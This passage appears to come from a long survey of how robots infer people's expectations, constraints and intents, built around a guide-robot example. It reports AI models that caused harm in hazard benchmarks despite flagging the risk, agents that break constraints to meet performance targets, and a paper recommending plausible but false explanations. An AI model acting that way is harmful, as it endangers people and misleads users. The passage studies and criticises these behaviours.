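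But this explanation can fail later if the person learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. If they still don't know that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that no further true information about the robot's model can undo. For Fetch, this explanation is that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

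Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner that chooses the plan and the explanation together. It considers only plans that will look optimal to the person after the explanation, and minimises the number of corrections in the explanation plus α times the extra effort the plan requires of the robot. In the bridge example, explaining scores 1 for its single correction and following the expected route scores 5α for its five extra minutes, so the planner explains when α exceeds 0.2. α weights the robot's extra effort, whereas *w* weights the person's surprise.

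This search is slow because every correction creates a new planning problem. Test problems took between 1 and 45 seconds with two differences between the models, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes with ten. A guide robot choosing between three known routes would need far less computation, but one searching through differences across a whole city would need shortcuts.

The search also assumes that the robot knows the person's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic, since spelling out everything one believes is cumbersome. Its system uses a large language model to predict the relevant difference from the user's question. This seems sensible, because a handler who asks "why aren't we taking the bridge?" has shown which belief needs correcting. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes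 another option, which is to find an explanation that works for every model the person might plausibly have.

### How people respond to expected plans and explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues tested their planner's output on 27 people, who played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Each participant saw 12 possibly outdated maps, each with a route drawn on it, and judged whether the route was optimal. They could pay for an explanation that corrected the map. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that were optimal on the commander's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

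People asked for explanations significantly less often when the route was already the best one on their map, but they still asked about a third of the time. The scoring partly accounts for this. Players gained 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. A wrong judgment therefore left them 70 points worse off than a correct one, so an explanation was worth requesting if it improved their chance of being right by about 7 percentage points.

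People are also imperfect planners who can't always recognise the best route on a map in front of them, although the cost gap assumes they can. This suggests that a robot may need to reassure people even about plans it calculates to be perfectly explicable. Players also seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other, so the right weights probably differ from person to person.

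This is one small study, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. The paper reports 382 map problems that required explanations, but 27 people with 12 maps each would produce only 324 problems in total. Just 40 problems involved fully explicable routes.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a study that reversed the roles and had participants explain a plan to a teammate whose map might differ from theirs. When participants were asked to give as little information as possible, most of their explanations were minimally complete. In another study, most people who received such explanations could tell whether a plan was valid and optimal. These results are encouraging, but the book gives no figures for either majority, and both studies used floor maps, where corrections are easy to show. Correcting a handler's belief about what the robot can sense may be harder.

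To set *w*, designers would need to know how much an unexpected action bothers someone. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) offers a way to measure something close to this. Its 33 participants, all from academic institutions, rated from 1 to 5 how much the behaviour of a household robot pictured in a kitchen surprised them, and said whether they would like an explanation. The researchers then used a regression to test whether surprise predicted the wish for an explanation. A questionnaire like this can quantify the relationship, but answering "yes" on a form takes no effort, and a handler on a busy pavement might prefer the robot to keep quiet.

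Larger studies don't necessarily settle how much explanation people want. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) randomly assigned 131 people to two groups, one of which received explanations through a large language model, and paid bonuses of up to £5 based on how good a plan they reached. The study kept only participants who had used the explanation interface at least once, which makes sense for comparing two interfaces but excludes people who would have done without explanations.

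### Conforming to false expectations

Why should the robot give any weight to the handler's mistake about the bridge? In the search-and-rescue study, matching the commander's outdated map nearly tripled the cost of the route. In Kambhampati's example, debris blocks the path that a commander expects a robot to take. The robot can clear the debris and follow the expected path, or take a better one and tell the commander about the blockage.

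The waste is a good reason for a robot not to conform automatically, but explicable planning doesn't require it to. Explicable planning penalizes surprising behavior, and the robot conforms only if the alternatives are worse. They rarely are when explaining is easy. In the bridge example, the expected route could be better only if an explanation took more than five minutes. Conforming makes more sense when communication is difficult. Chakraborti and colleagues mention a Mars rover and a robot in a collapsed building, both of which may have little bandwidth.

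The objection that conforming misleads people is harder to answer. The handler will discover that the bridge is closed when she reaches the barrier, but many false beliefs don't get corrected this way. Suppose she wrongly believes that the robot can't manage stairs, and it always takes the ramp to suit her. Every trip then seems to confirm her mistake, and she may keep avoiding places that have no ramp. The formula leaves out this harm because it includes only the gap on the current trip. A robot that will work with someone for years should therefore put more weight on correcting her model than a single trip would justify.

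Explanations can mislead too. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) suggests that when a user asks a service robot about surprising behaviour, a plausible explanation that the user is likely to understand or accept may be better than a true one. This seems like bad advice for a guide robot. If it falsely told the handler that the bridge was crowded, she would accept the underpass today but expect the bridge again tomorrow.

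Model reconciliation rules out that answer because every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Without this restriction, a similar search could find effective lies. But a correction that agrees with the robot's model may still be false, since the robot's map may be out of date. A minimal explanation also leaves some false beliefs in place by design. That is fine if the handler only wants to reach the pharmacy. If she will be planning her own routes next week, she also needs to know how long the closure will last, even though that doesn't affect today's route.

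## Constraints: what people require, stated or not

A handler who tells her guide robot to take her to the pharmacy would be annoyed if it led her through a flower bed, even though she never told it to avoid them. Staying out of flower beds is a constraint, a limit on how the robot may pursue any goal she gives it.

Her goal is to reach the pharmacy, and it ends once she has been there, but the constraint still holds on the way home. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that a preference compares alternatives. She might prefer a shady street to a sunny one, but she would take the sunny one if the other were closed. A norm is a rule that a community upholds. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), the roboticist Matthias Scheutz describes norms as "less about individual assessment, and more a social regulatory mechanism". The norm against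 trampling flower beds protects other people, so it limits the robot even if its handler doesn't care about flowers. Other constraints come from her alone, such as avoiding stairs because of a bad knee.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint rules an action out completely. A soft constraint gives the action a cost, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. If *R* is the reward for a plan and *v* is the number of times the plan violates the constraint, the robot solves one of two problems:

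- hard: maximise *R*, considering only plans with *v* = 0
- soft: maximise *R* − λ*v*, where λ is the cost of one violation

Suppose the robot loses a point for every minute of walking, and λ is 5. It won't cross a flower bed to save one minute, but it will if the path is closed and the only other route takes ten minutes longer. Under a hard constraint, it would take the longer route, and if there were no other route it would have to stop.

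A soft constraint seems right for flower beds, since people would want the robot to cross one if its handler were having a heart attack. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that other requirements, such as a car not hitting pedestrians, are more naturally hard. But every route through a city carries some chance of a collision, so a robot that had to reduce this chance to zero could never set out. Designers therefore have to choose a maximum risk, which depends on how much risk people will accept.

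### What people leave unsaid

If someone asks you to fetch something "without waking the baby", you know to move carefully and quietly. Leahy and Siu (2024) note in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* that most people would do this anyway if they saw a sleeping baby. The speaker can leave out the constraint if the listener notices the baby and knows that people want sleeping babies to stay asleep.

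Leahy and Siu argue that designers must spell out such expectations for robots, and they list 15 that people typically have of each other. For example, people expect others to be truthful, relevant and as informative as necessary when they communicate. They also expect others to move smoothly and efficiently towards their goals, and they take unusual speed as a sign of urgency. Leahy and Siu also note where an expectation may not hold, for example among neurodivergent people or outside Western legal traditions.

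Engineers can find the expectations specific to a job with an interview method adapted from one that designers use to study human experts. An expert divides the task into three to six steps, explains what knowledge each decision requires, and talks through a difficult scenario. Experts often forget to mention what they do automatically, so engineers should also watch them work. The engineers draw up a table with the expectations along one side and the parts of the robot along the other. The table might show that a common type of motion planner produces jerky paths that people will dislike. If the engineers decide to violate an expectation anyway, they should warn users and explain why.

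This is a sensible checklist, but Leahy and Siu leave testing it to future work, and its entries are an odd mixture. One entry, the tendency to treat outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about them, is a bias and not something people require of a robot. Another is the legal principle that everything not forbidden is allowed. A robot that followed this principle and met the expectation of efficient movement would go straight through the flower bed. A guide-dog trainer might not think to mention flower beds in an interview either, so the robot may have to discover this constraint itself.

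### Watching what people avoid

Suppose the path round the flower bed takes two minutes and cutting across takes one. The robot watches ten pedestrians all take the path. Each spends an extra minute, which suggests that something rules out the shortcut.

Scobee and Sastry turn this reasoning into a calculation. They start with a model of the task that has no constraints, and assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better routes. The probability that someone takes route ξ is

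P(ξ) = *e*<sup>β*R*(ξ)</sup> / *Z*,

where *R*(ξ) is the route's reward, β measures how reliably people choose the best route, and *Z* is the sum of *e*<sup>β*R*</sup> over all possible routes. A set of constraints *C* removes every route that violates it from this sum. The probability of *N* independent demonstrations *D* is then

P(*D* | *C*) = ∏ *e*<sup>β*R*(ξ)</sup> / *Z*(*C*)<sup>*N*</sup>

if none of them violates *C*, and zero if any does. The numerator is the same for every constraint that the demonstrations obey. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that makes *Z*(*C*) smallest, by removing the routes people would most probably have taken if they could.

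If the reward is minus the number of minutes and β is 1, a pedestrian who is free to use either route takes the path 27% of the time, and the chance that all ten do is about two in a million. If the flower bed is off limits, the path is the only route and the chance is 1, so the constraint makes the observations about 500,000 times more likely. If people care much less about saving time, with β at 0.1, that factor falls to about 1,700. The method therefore needs a model of how people choose before it can infer what they are avoiding.

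A program could raise the likelihood further by forbidding everything that nobody did. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry's program adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit too little. They first used walks without an obstacle to learn how people weigh distance, then tested the program on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. The program correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the room, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three clear ones as forbidden.

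A norm is harder to learn than a physical obstacle because people can violate it. If an eleventh pedestrian cuts across the flower bed, the probability of the demonstrations under the constraint drops to zero, and the program can no longer learn the constraint. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this problem and suggest that future work relax the requirement that every demonstration satisfy the constraint.

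The program also has to know the reward already. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour. For example, the pedestrians may have chosen their route only to keep their shoes clean. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers what is physically infeasible as well as what is prohibited, so the program can't distinguish a norm from a fence that the robot could step over. It also learns little about routes that pedestrians would never want to take, such as under café tables, where a knee-high robot might save time.

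### Reading the state people leave behind

At dawn there may be nobody to watch, but the robot can still see that the flower bed has no footprints. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, so the state of a place is evidence of what they want. Their program considers every past τ that could have led to the present state *s*<sub>0</sub>:

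P(*s*<sub>0</sub> | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ).

Here θ describes how much a person cares about each feature of the world, such as the number of broken vases. The program looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely.

Suppose ten people have passed since a gardener last raked the soil. If they were free to cut across, each would have had a 73% chance of doing so, so the chance of finding no footprints is again about two in a million. The robot learns as much from the bare soil as it would from watching them, provided it knows how many people came by and that footprints last. If the gardener raked the soil five minutes ago, the robot can learn nothing from the missing footprints. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses a similar example, in which a robot infers from a pristine carpet that people avoid walking on it.

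Shah and colleagues tested the program in small simulated rooms. It learned to walk round a vase that a person could easily have broken but hadn't. It also learned to put batteries in a toy train, because someone had evidently been keeping the train running. A simpler rule, which penalised any change to the room, made the robot break the moving train immediately so that the train would stay in the same place.

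The program failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the program learned nothing and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it wasn't given her starting point, because she would have passed the vase from some of the possible ones. A flower bed in a corner that nobody needs to cross presents the same problem.

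These tests assumed the program knew exactly how the rooms worked and which features might matter. A follow-up method, in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), behaved the same way in those rooms. Both methods also learn from whatever people have done, including things most people disapprove of. If a few people have worn a track across the flower bed, the robot may conclude that nobody minds. Even when the robot infers the right constraint, it is a soft one, and designers still have to decide how to weigh it against the errand.

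### Asking which side effects matter

The robot could ask people what they require. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of the world into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves the last group alone until someone says it may change them.

Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot first discards any feature that it would have no reason to change, whatever the answers to its other questions. It then chooses a question *q* about a fixed number of the remaining features. Let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the best plan available after asking *q*, if *c* is the set of features that the user really doesn't mind changing. The maximum regret of the question is

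MR(*q*) = max over *q*′ and *c* of [*u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)],

which is the most the robot could lose by asking *q* instead of some other question *q*′. It asks the question with the lowest maximum regret.

Suppose the robot can ask about only one shortcut and can use only one. Crossing the flower bed would save 60 seconds, opening a garden gate 45, and moving a café chair 10. If it asks about the flower bed, the worst case is that the answer is no but the gate would have been fine, and the robot loses the 45 seconds it could have saved. If it asks about the gate or the chair, the worst case is that the answer is no but the flower bed would have been fine, and it loses 60. So it asks its handler whether it may walk through the flower bed.

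Most people would find this question silly because the answer is obviously no. The robot asks it because maximum regret doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. If 5% of people would allow the flower bed and 50% would allow the gate, asking about the flower bed saves an average of three seconds, compared with 22.5 for the gate. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that assigns a probability to the user saying that a feature is free to change. But to ask sensible questions, the robot needs different probabilities for flower beds and gates, which requires a model of what people mind.

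The handler may also be the wrong person to ask. She can't see the flower bed and doesn't own it, so her permission doesn't settle whether the robot may trample it. The tests didn't raise this issue because they involved no people. In 1,500 simulated offices with randomly placed carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, addresses cases where the robot starts without a safe plan. It tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. But the robot is cautious only about features that its designers included. If its model doesn't represent the condition of the flowers, it will treat crossing them as harmless.

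### Do current systems respect unstated constraints?

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may have learned that people don't want robots to trample flowers or wake babies. Recent tests suggest that they often learn such requirements but don't reliably act on them.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 tasks on a simulated phone. In one, the user asks to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. To do this well, the model has to notice that the phone is set to stereo and that the sound is shifted to one side, and fix both settings. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks and 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. A common reason models met only some of the requirements was that they hadn't looked for relevant information before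 acting.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models also couldn't ask the user questions, and newer models have since replaced them.

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve more recent models on physical hazards. The models, which take images and text as input, controlled a simulated robot arm in 91 dangerous household scenes. In some scenes, only the image revealed the hazard, such as a cat in the way of a microwave door that the robot was told to close. In others, the instruction was enough to reveal it, as when the robot was told to put a knife on a baby. No task could be completed safely, so the robot should have refused them all. The researchers also showed each model the same scenes and instructions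 without giving it control of the robot, and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky.

| Model | Called the instruction risky | Caused harm when only the image showed the hazard | Caused harm when the words showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 37.3% | 9.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 42.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 52.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 83.3% | 42.0% |
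| All twelve models | 87.3% | 49.7% | 25.2% |

The gap between recognising a risk and acting on it is large, but the first column overstates how well the models recognise risks. The question prompted them to look for a risk, and the researchers asked it only about dangerous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The models' written comments still suggest this gap, because in 49% of the harmful episodes they never mentioned the victim or recognised the hazard. Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

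Chang and colleagues also tested eight models that turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. These models almost never held back, and they did little harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. After extra training on harmless tasks, one model caused harm in 34.6% of episodes, up from 19.0%.

Other tests show that robots can break things while completing a task, which *SafeCasa* (2026) calls "unsafe-success". In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), one robot model succeeded at 96.6% of tasks but scored 77.6% for safety. On a set of household tasks, the model with the highest success rate ranked sixth of nine on safety. Violations on those tasks included bumping into fixtures and disturbing objects unrelated to the task.

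### The letter and the spirit of a norm

A robot can also obey a constraint without doing what people intended by it. Suppose a guide robot has learned never to step on flower beds. It walks along the edge of the path, so its handler, walking beside it, tramples the flowers. If a car mounts the pavement and the only escape is across the bed, a robot that treats the rule as a hard constraint will stay where it is.

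Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that purely data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning cannot adequately capture it. They think robots will need to combine learning from data with common-sense inference. The flower bed example supports their view. A robot that watches pedestrians keep to the path can learn where they don't walk, but not that they are protecting the flowers. It needs to know this to handle either case correctly.

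Claude Fable 5.2 made a similar mistake in Chang and colleagues' test. It put medicine next to a baby while taking care to stay "clear of the baby". It avoided hitting the baby, but the danger was that the baby might swallow the medicine.

A system that reasons about the purpose of a norm may end up justifying convenient exceptions to it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for a similar failure, in which agents understand a constraint but break it to improve a performance target. A robot that follows the letter of its rules is at least easier to predict and check.

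Writing norms down explicitly, for example in a formal rule language, makes exceptions easier to examine. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that a robot with explicit norms can cite them to justify what it did, even when two of them conflict, whereas a robot that has only learned which actions to take cannot represent the conflict. A robot with explicit norms could also cite one when refusing a command, as robots built by Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, already do. But the rule "do not step on flower beds", even when explicit, does not cover where the handler steps. To keep her off the flowers too, the robot would have to represent the rule's purpose.

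## Intents: what a person is trying to achieve

Like a rule, a command has a purpose that its words may leave out. Suppose the handler leaves a shop by an unfamiliar door and loses her bearings. She wants to go to the pharmacy and says "left" because she believes it is four minutes' walk that way. It is actually four minutes to the right, and going left would get her there only by a six-minute loop.

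### From the command to the person's values

Her command is "left", and her immediate goal is to reach the pharmacy. Her plan is to take this turn and follow the street to the door. She also has a wider interest in staying healthy, which the medicine serves, and she values finding her own way. If the robot obeys, it sets back her goal. If it turns right without telling her, it serves her goal but overrides her wish to navigate for herself.

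The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three uses of "intention", and all three apply here. She intends to collect her medicine today, she turns left with the intention of reaching the pharmacy, and she turns left intentionally. The robot receives only the command to turn left and has to infer the rest.

The most influential account of how these fit together is the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. The handler's plan is partial because she has decided to go to the pharmacy but not which side of the street to walk on. According to a later summary, *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, such a plan gives a person a problem to solve, which in her case is how to get there. The plan also rules out options that don't fit, such as a long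 stop that would make her arrive after closing time. It is fairly stable too, so she doesn't reconsider the errand at every corner.

Bratman also distinguishes the effects someone intends from those she merely expects. The handler may expect her route to pass a noisy building site, but she doesn't intend to hear the drilling, and she wouldn't mind if the robot found a quieter street.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, expressed much of this in logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise the two main cases. An agent with a "fanatical" commitment keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal when it comes to believe that some further condition holds. The handler's commitment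 to turning left is relative to her belief that the pharmacy is that way. If she learned that it isn't, she would give up the turn but continue the errand.

This suggests that when a command conflicts with a person's goal, a robot can usefully consider what she would give up if she knew what it knows. To do this, it needs to know her plan as well as her goal. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a guide robot that could safely take the next turn its handler requests, but recognises that the route will lead to a crossing she can't safely manage. A robot that has inferred her plan can propose another route to her destination before taking the turn, instead of discovering the problem at the crossing.

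### Which of these should a machine follow?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six things a machine might follow and finds problems with all of them. Applied to the corner, they give quite different robots:

| The robot follows her | What it does | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Turns left | Literal obedience can defeat her purpose |
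| Expressed intentions | Heads for the pharmacy | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Heads for the café, where she usually goes | People choose things that are bad for them |
| Informed preferences | Takes her home if the pharmacy is shut, as she would want if she knew | A well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | Takes a longer route because she needs the exercise | What is good for her may wrong somebody else |
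| Values | Stops to help someone who has fallen | People disagree about values, and someone has to choose |

Gabriel adds that preferences adapt to circumstances. Someone who has spent years unable to cross town alone may have stopped wanting to, and a robot that learned from her past trips would never suggest the trip. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar point about software that infers what people want from their clicks and gives it to them.

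Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, such as letting people direct the machine within limits that protect others. But his account of values is loose, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that it is hard to put into practice. The paper defines values more narrowly, as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. By that definition, the handler's liking for quiet streets could be a value if she would choose them for their own sake.

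For a guide robot on an ordinary errand, the user's expressed intentions seem the best default. These are the intentions she would keep after learning that she had lost her bearings. A robot that served her interests directly might lengthen her walk for her own good without asking, which most adults would resent. Her interests and other people's claims matter more as limits on what the robot will do for her.

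### Inferring a goal from an action

A system can infer her intention by inverse planning, which starts with an action and works out which goals would explain it. The method uses Bayes' rule, as an observer can when guessing a robot's destination from its motion. The probability of a goal is proportional to its prior (how likely it was before she said anything) times the probability that a roughly rational person with that goal would act as she did. That second probability can come from the model of choice that Scobee and Sastry used for routes, in which the probability of an action is proportional to *e*<sup>−cost</sup>.

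Suppose the handler is going to either the pharmacy or the café. The robot gives the pharmacy a prior probability of 0.3 because she visits the café more often. The cost of each walk is the number of minutes she believes it would take.

| Goal | Prior | Cost by left | Cost by right | Chance she says "left" | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 0.3 | 4 | 6 | 0.881 | 0.264 |
| Café | 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.033 |

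If she wants the pharmacy, the chance of "left" is *e*<sup>−4</sup> / (*e*<sup>−4</sup> + *e*<sup>−6</sup>), or 0.881. After "left", the probability that she wants the pharmacy is 0.264 / (0.264 + 0.033), or about 0.89. This is nearly triple the earlier probability, because someone going to the café would hardly ever turn left. If people were much less sensitive to cost, so that the robot multiplied every cost by 0.1, the probability would rise only to 0.36.

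These figures reflect what she believes, but she has left and right the wrong way round. On the robot's map, the pharmacy is 6 by the left route and 4 by the right, and the café is 4 by the left and 7 by the right. If the robot used its own map to interpret her command, it would give the pharmacy a probability of only 0.05 and the café 0.95. It would take her to the café while appearing to obey her.

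The robot therefore needs an estimate of what she believes as well as a list of places she might be going. If it thinks she is as likely to be disoriented as not, the two readings of "left" cancel out and the probability of the pharmacy stays at 0.3. The same behaviour can fit several combinations of beliefs and goals, just as it can fit several combinations of rewards and constraints, so the robot would need other evidence, such as which door she came out of.

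The robot's inference also depends on its list of possible goals. If she is going to the post office and that goal isn't on the list, the robot won't infer it, however much evidence it gets.

### Commands as evidence of what someone expected

Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan have developed a theory of misstated objectives. They argue that people choose a goal or reward function because they expect it to produce a certain result, and that their expectations depend on what they believe about the machine. The machine should therefore try to determine what result the person expected when they gave the instruction.

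In *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The closest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and the user wants tea made with good ones but hasn't said so. The user also gives the robot a plan, which is to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the plan. It can still learn from it:

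1. It simulates the plan in the user's model of the robot, in which it can climb, and lists everything that would be true at the end. There would be tea, it would contain good leaves, and the robot would have used the ladder.
2. It assumes that the real goal includes the stated one and otherwise contains only things on this list.
3. If it can achieve everything on the list, it does so and has no need to ask anything.
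4. If it can't, it asks about individual items, such as whether the user minds if it doesn't use the ladder.

To decide what to ask, the robot estimates how likely each item is to be part of the goal. The probability is proportional to *e*<sup>−β*d*</sup>, where *d* is how much more the user's plan costs than the lowest-cost plan, in the user's model, that achieves the stated goal plus that item. β again measures how reliably people choose. Suppose the handler asks for the pharmacy but dictates a six-minute route past a postbox, although she believes the direct route takes four. Wanting to post a letter would explain the extra two minutes. With β at 1, posting a letter gets about seven times the weight of an item that the direct route would also have achieved.

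The robot has to ask specific questions. "Is that all you want?" won't work, because people don't think to mention that tea needs water. But they can answer if the robot asks whether they would mind tea without it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, deleting one part of each goal and some of the rules in the simulated user's model. In 13 of them, the robot asked no questions and still found a plan certain to satisfy the hidden goal. The method avoided far fewer questions in block-stacking problems, where in one case the robot asked an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7.

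*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to reward functions. It represents what someone expects as a set of requirements on how often the machine visits certain states, such as never entering the road and reaching the pharmacy at some point. A reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the machine breaks a requirement.

The paper's central example has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it, so any reward function that looks right to the supervisor will make the agent press the switch that leads to the unsafe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function for a machine to recover.

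This result is less general than it sounds because their definition attaches rewards to actions. The agent can't act once it reaches either end state, so the reward can depend only on which switch it presses. If designers could attach a reward to an end state, a point for reaching the safe one would work whichever switch led there. Similarly, a handler who is turned round at the corner would be led the wrong way by saying "left", but not by saying "take me to the pharmacy". People can guard against their own mistakes about how to reach an outcome by stating the outcome they want, although they may still leave out side effects that they believe impossible.

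The 2024 method looks for a safe policy by examining all the policies that would be optimal if the person's beliefs were true. If none of them visits a state, she might want to avoid it, and if all of them visit a state, she might want to reach it. The machine tries to satisfy all these possible requirements and asks her only about those that conflict. In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of an earlier method, which treats the stated reward as a clue to one true reward, broke between 0.9 and 6 requirements on average.

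The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the earlier one couldn't ask questions. Neither paper reports tests with people, and in both the robot knows exactly what the person believes, which the robot at the corner does not.

### Assistance games

So far the robot has treated the handler's command as a clue to interpret. But she knows that the robot is listening and can choose her words to help it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model both sides at once, in what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and at every step both receive the same reward,

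*R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*<sup>H</sup> and *a*<sup>R</sup> are their actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values, and updates this as it watches what she does.

As in Russell's proposal, the robot's only objective is to maximise the person's reward. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should make her some. If it simply copied her preferences, it would want coffee for itself.

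A robot that is uncertain where the handler wants to go has a reason to listen to her. Suppose her beliefs about the street are correct this time. If the robot sets off before she speaks, its best choice is to go right, because the café is the more likely destination, and the trip takes 4.6 minutes on average. If it waits for her to say "left" or "right" and follows her instruction, the average falls to about 4.2 minutes. Listening saves about 26 seconds per trip, so the robot should wait up to that long for her to speak. A robot that was certain she wanted the café would go right whatever she said, so listening would save it no time.

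The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, someone values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She can make two items, after which the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this choice at face value would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. She does better to make one of each, which loses her 0.02 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

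A robot that assumes people act as if nobody were watching will misread anyone who is trying to teach it. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots learned more from demonstrations designed to be informative than from efficient ones. The robots learned best when they expected the person to be moderately unreliable, rather than perfectly rational or random.

The theory's optimal solution assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible in reality. It is also computationally hard to find, because the robot has to plan over every possible θ. For years, researchers solved only assistance games with about twenty possible goals or fewer.

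### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build things from blocks. The person can see a blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't. Both gain a point for a correct change to the building and lose a point for an incorrect one.

They first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error. The assistant didn't know the goal, so most blocks it placed were wrong. Its early attempts mostly showed it that building loses points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, it built only about 7% of the house.

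AssistanceZero instead separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes everything that has happened so far and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the person needed 158 actions rather than 200.

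How well an assistant performed depended heavily on the simulated person it was trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people. Two of them pursued the goal almost optimally, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes when real people finished 42%, and they predicted real people's actions badly. Assistants trained with these two did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. The imitation data came from only five people and 18 building sessions, so even a small amount of human data can apparently produce better assistants than assuming people are rational.

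Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order:

| Assistant | Average helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a participant broke a block or two, it inferred the right height and removed the remaining extra blocks.

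This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from someone's actions and help before it is certain of that goal. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the way companies train chatbots. The imitation-trained assistant represented only the first stage of chatbot training, because Laidlaw and colleagues judged that the later stage, in which people rate a model's responses, didn't easily apply to the game. The participants' intent was also unusually clear, because it was drawn on the screen.

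### How well people and language models infer intent

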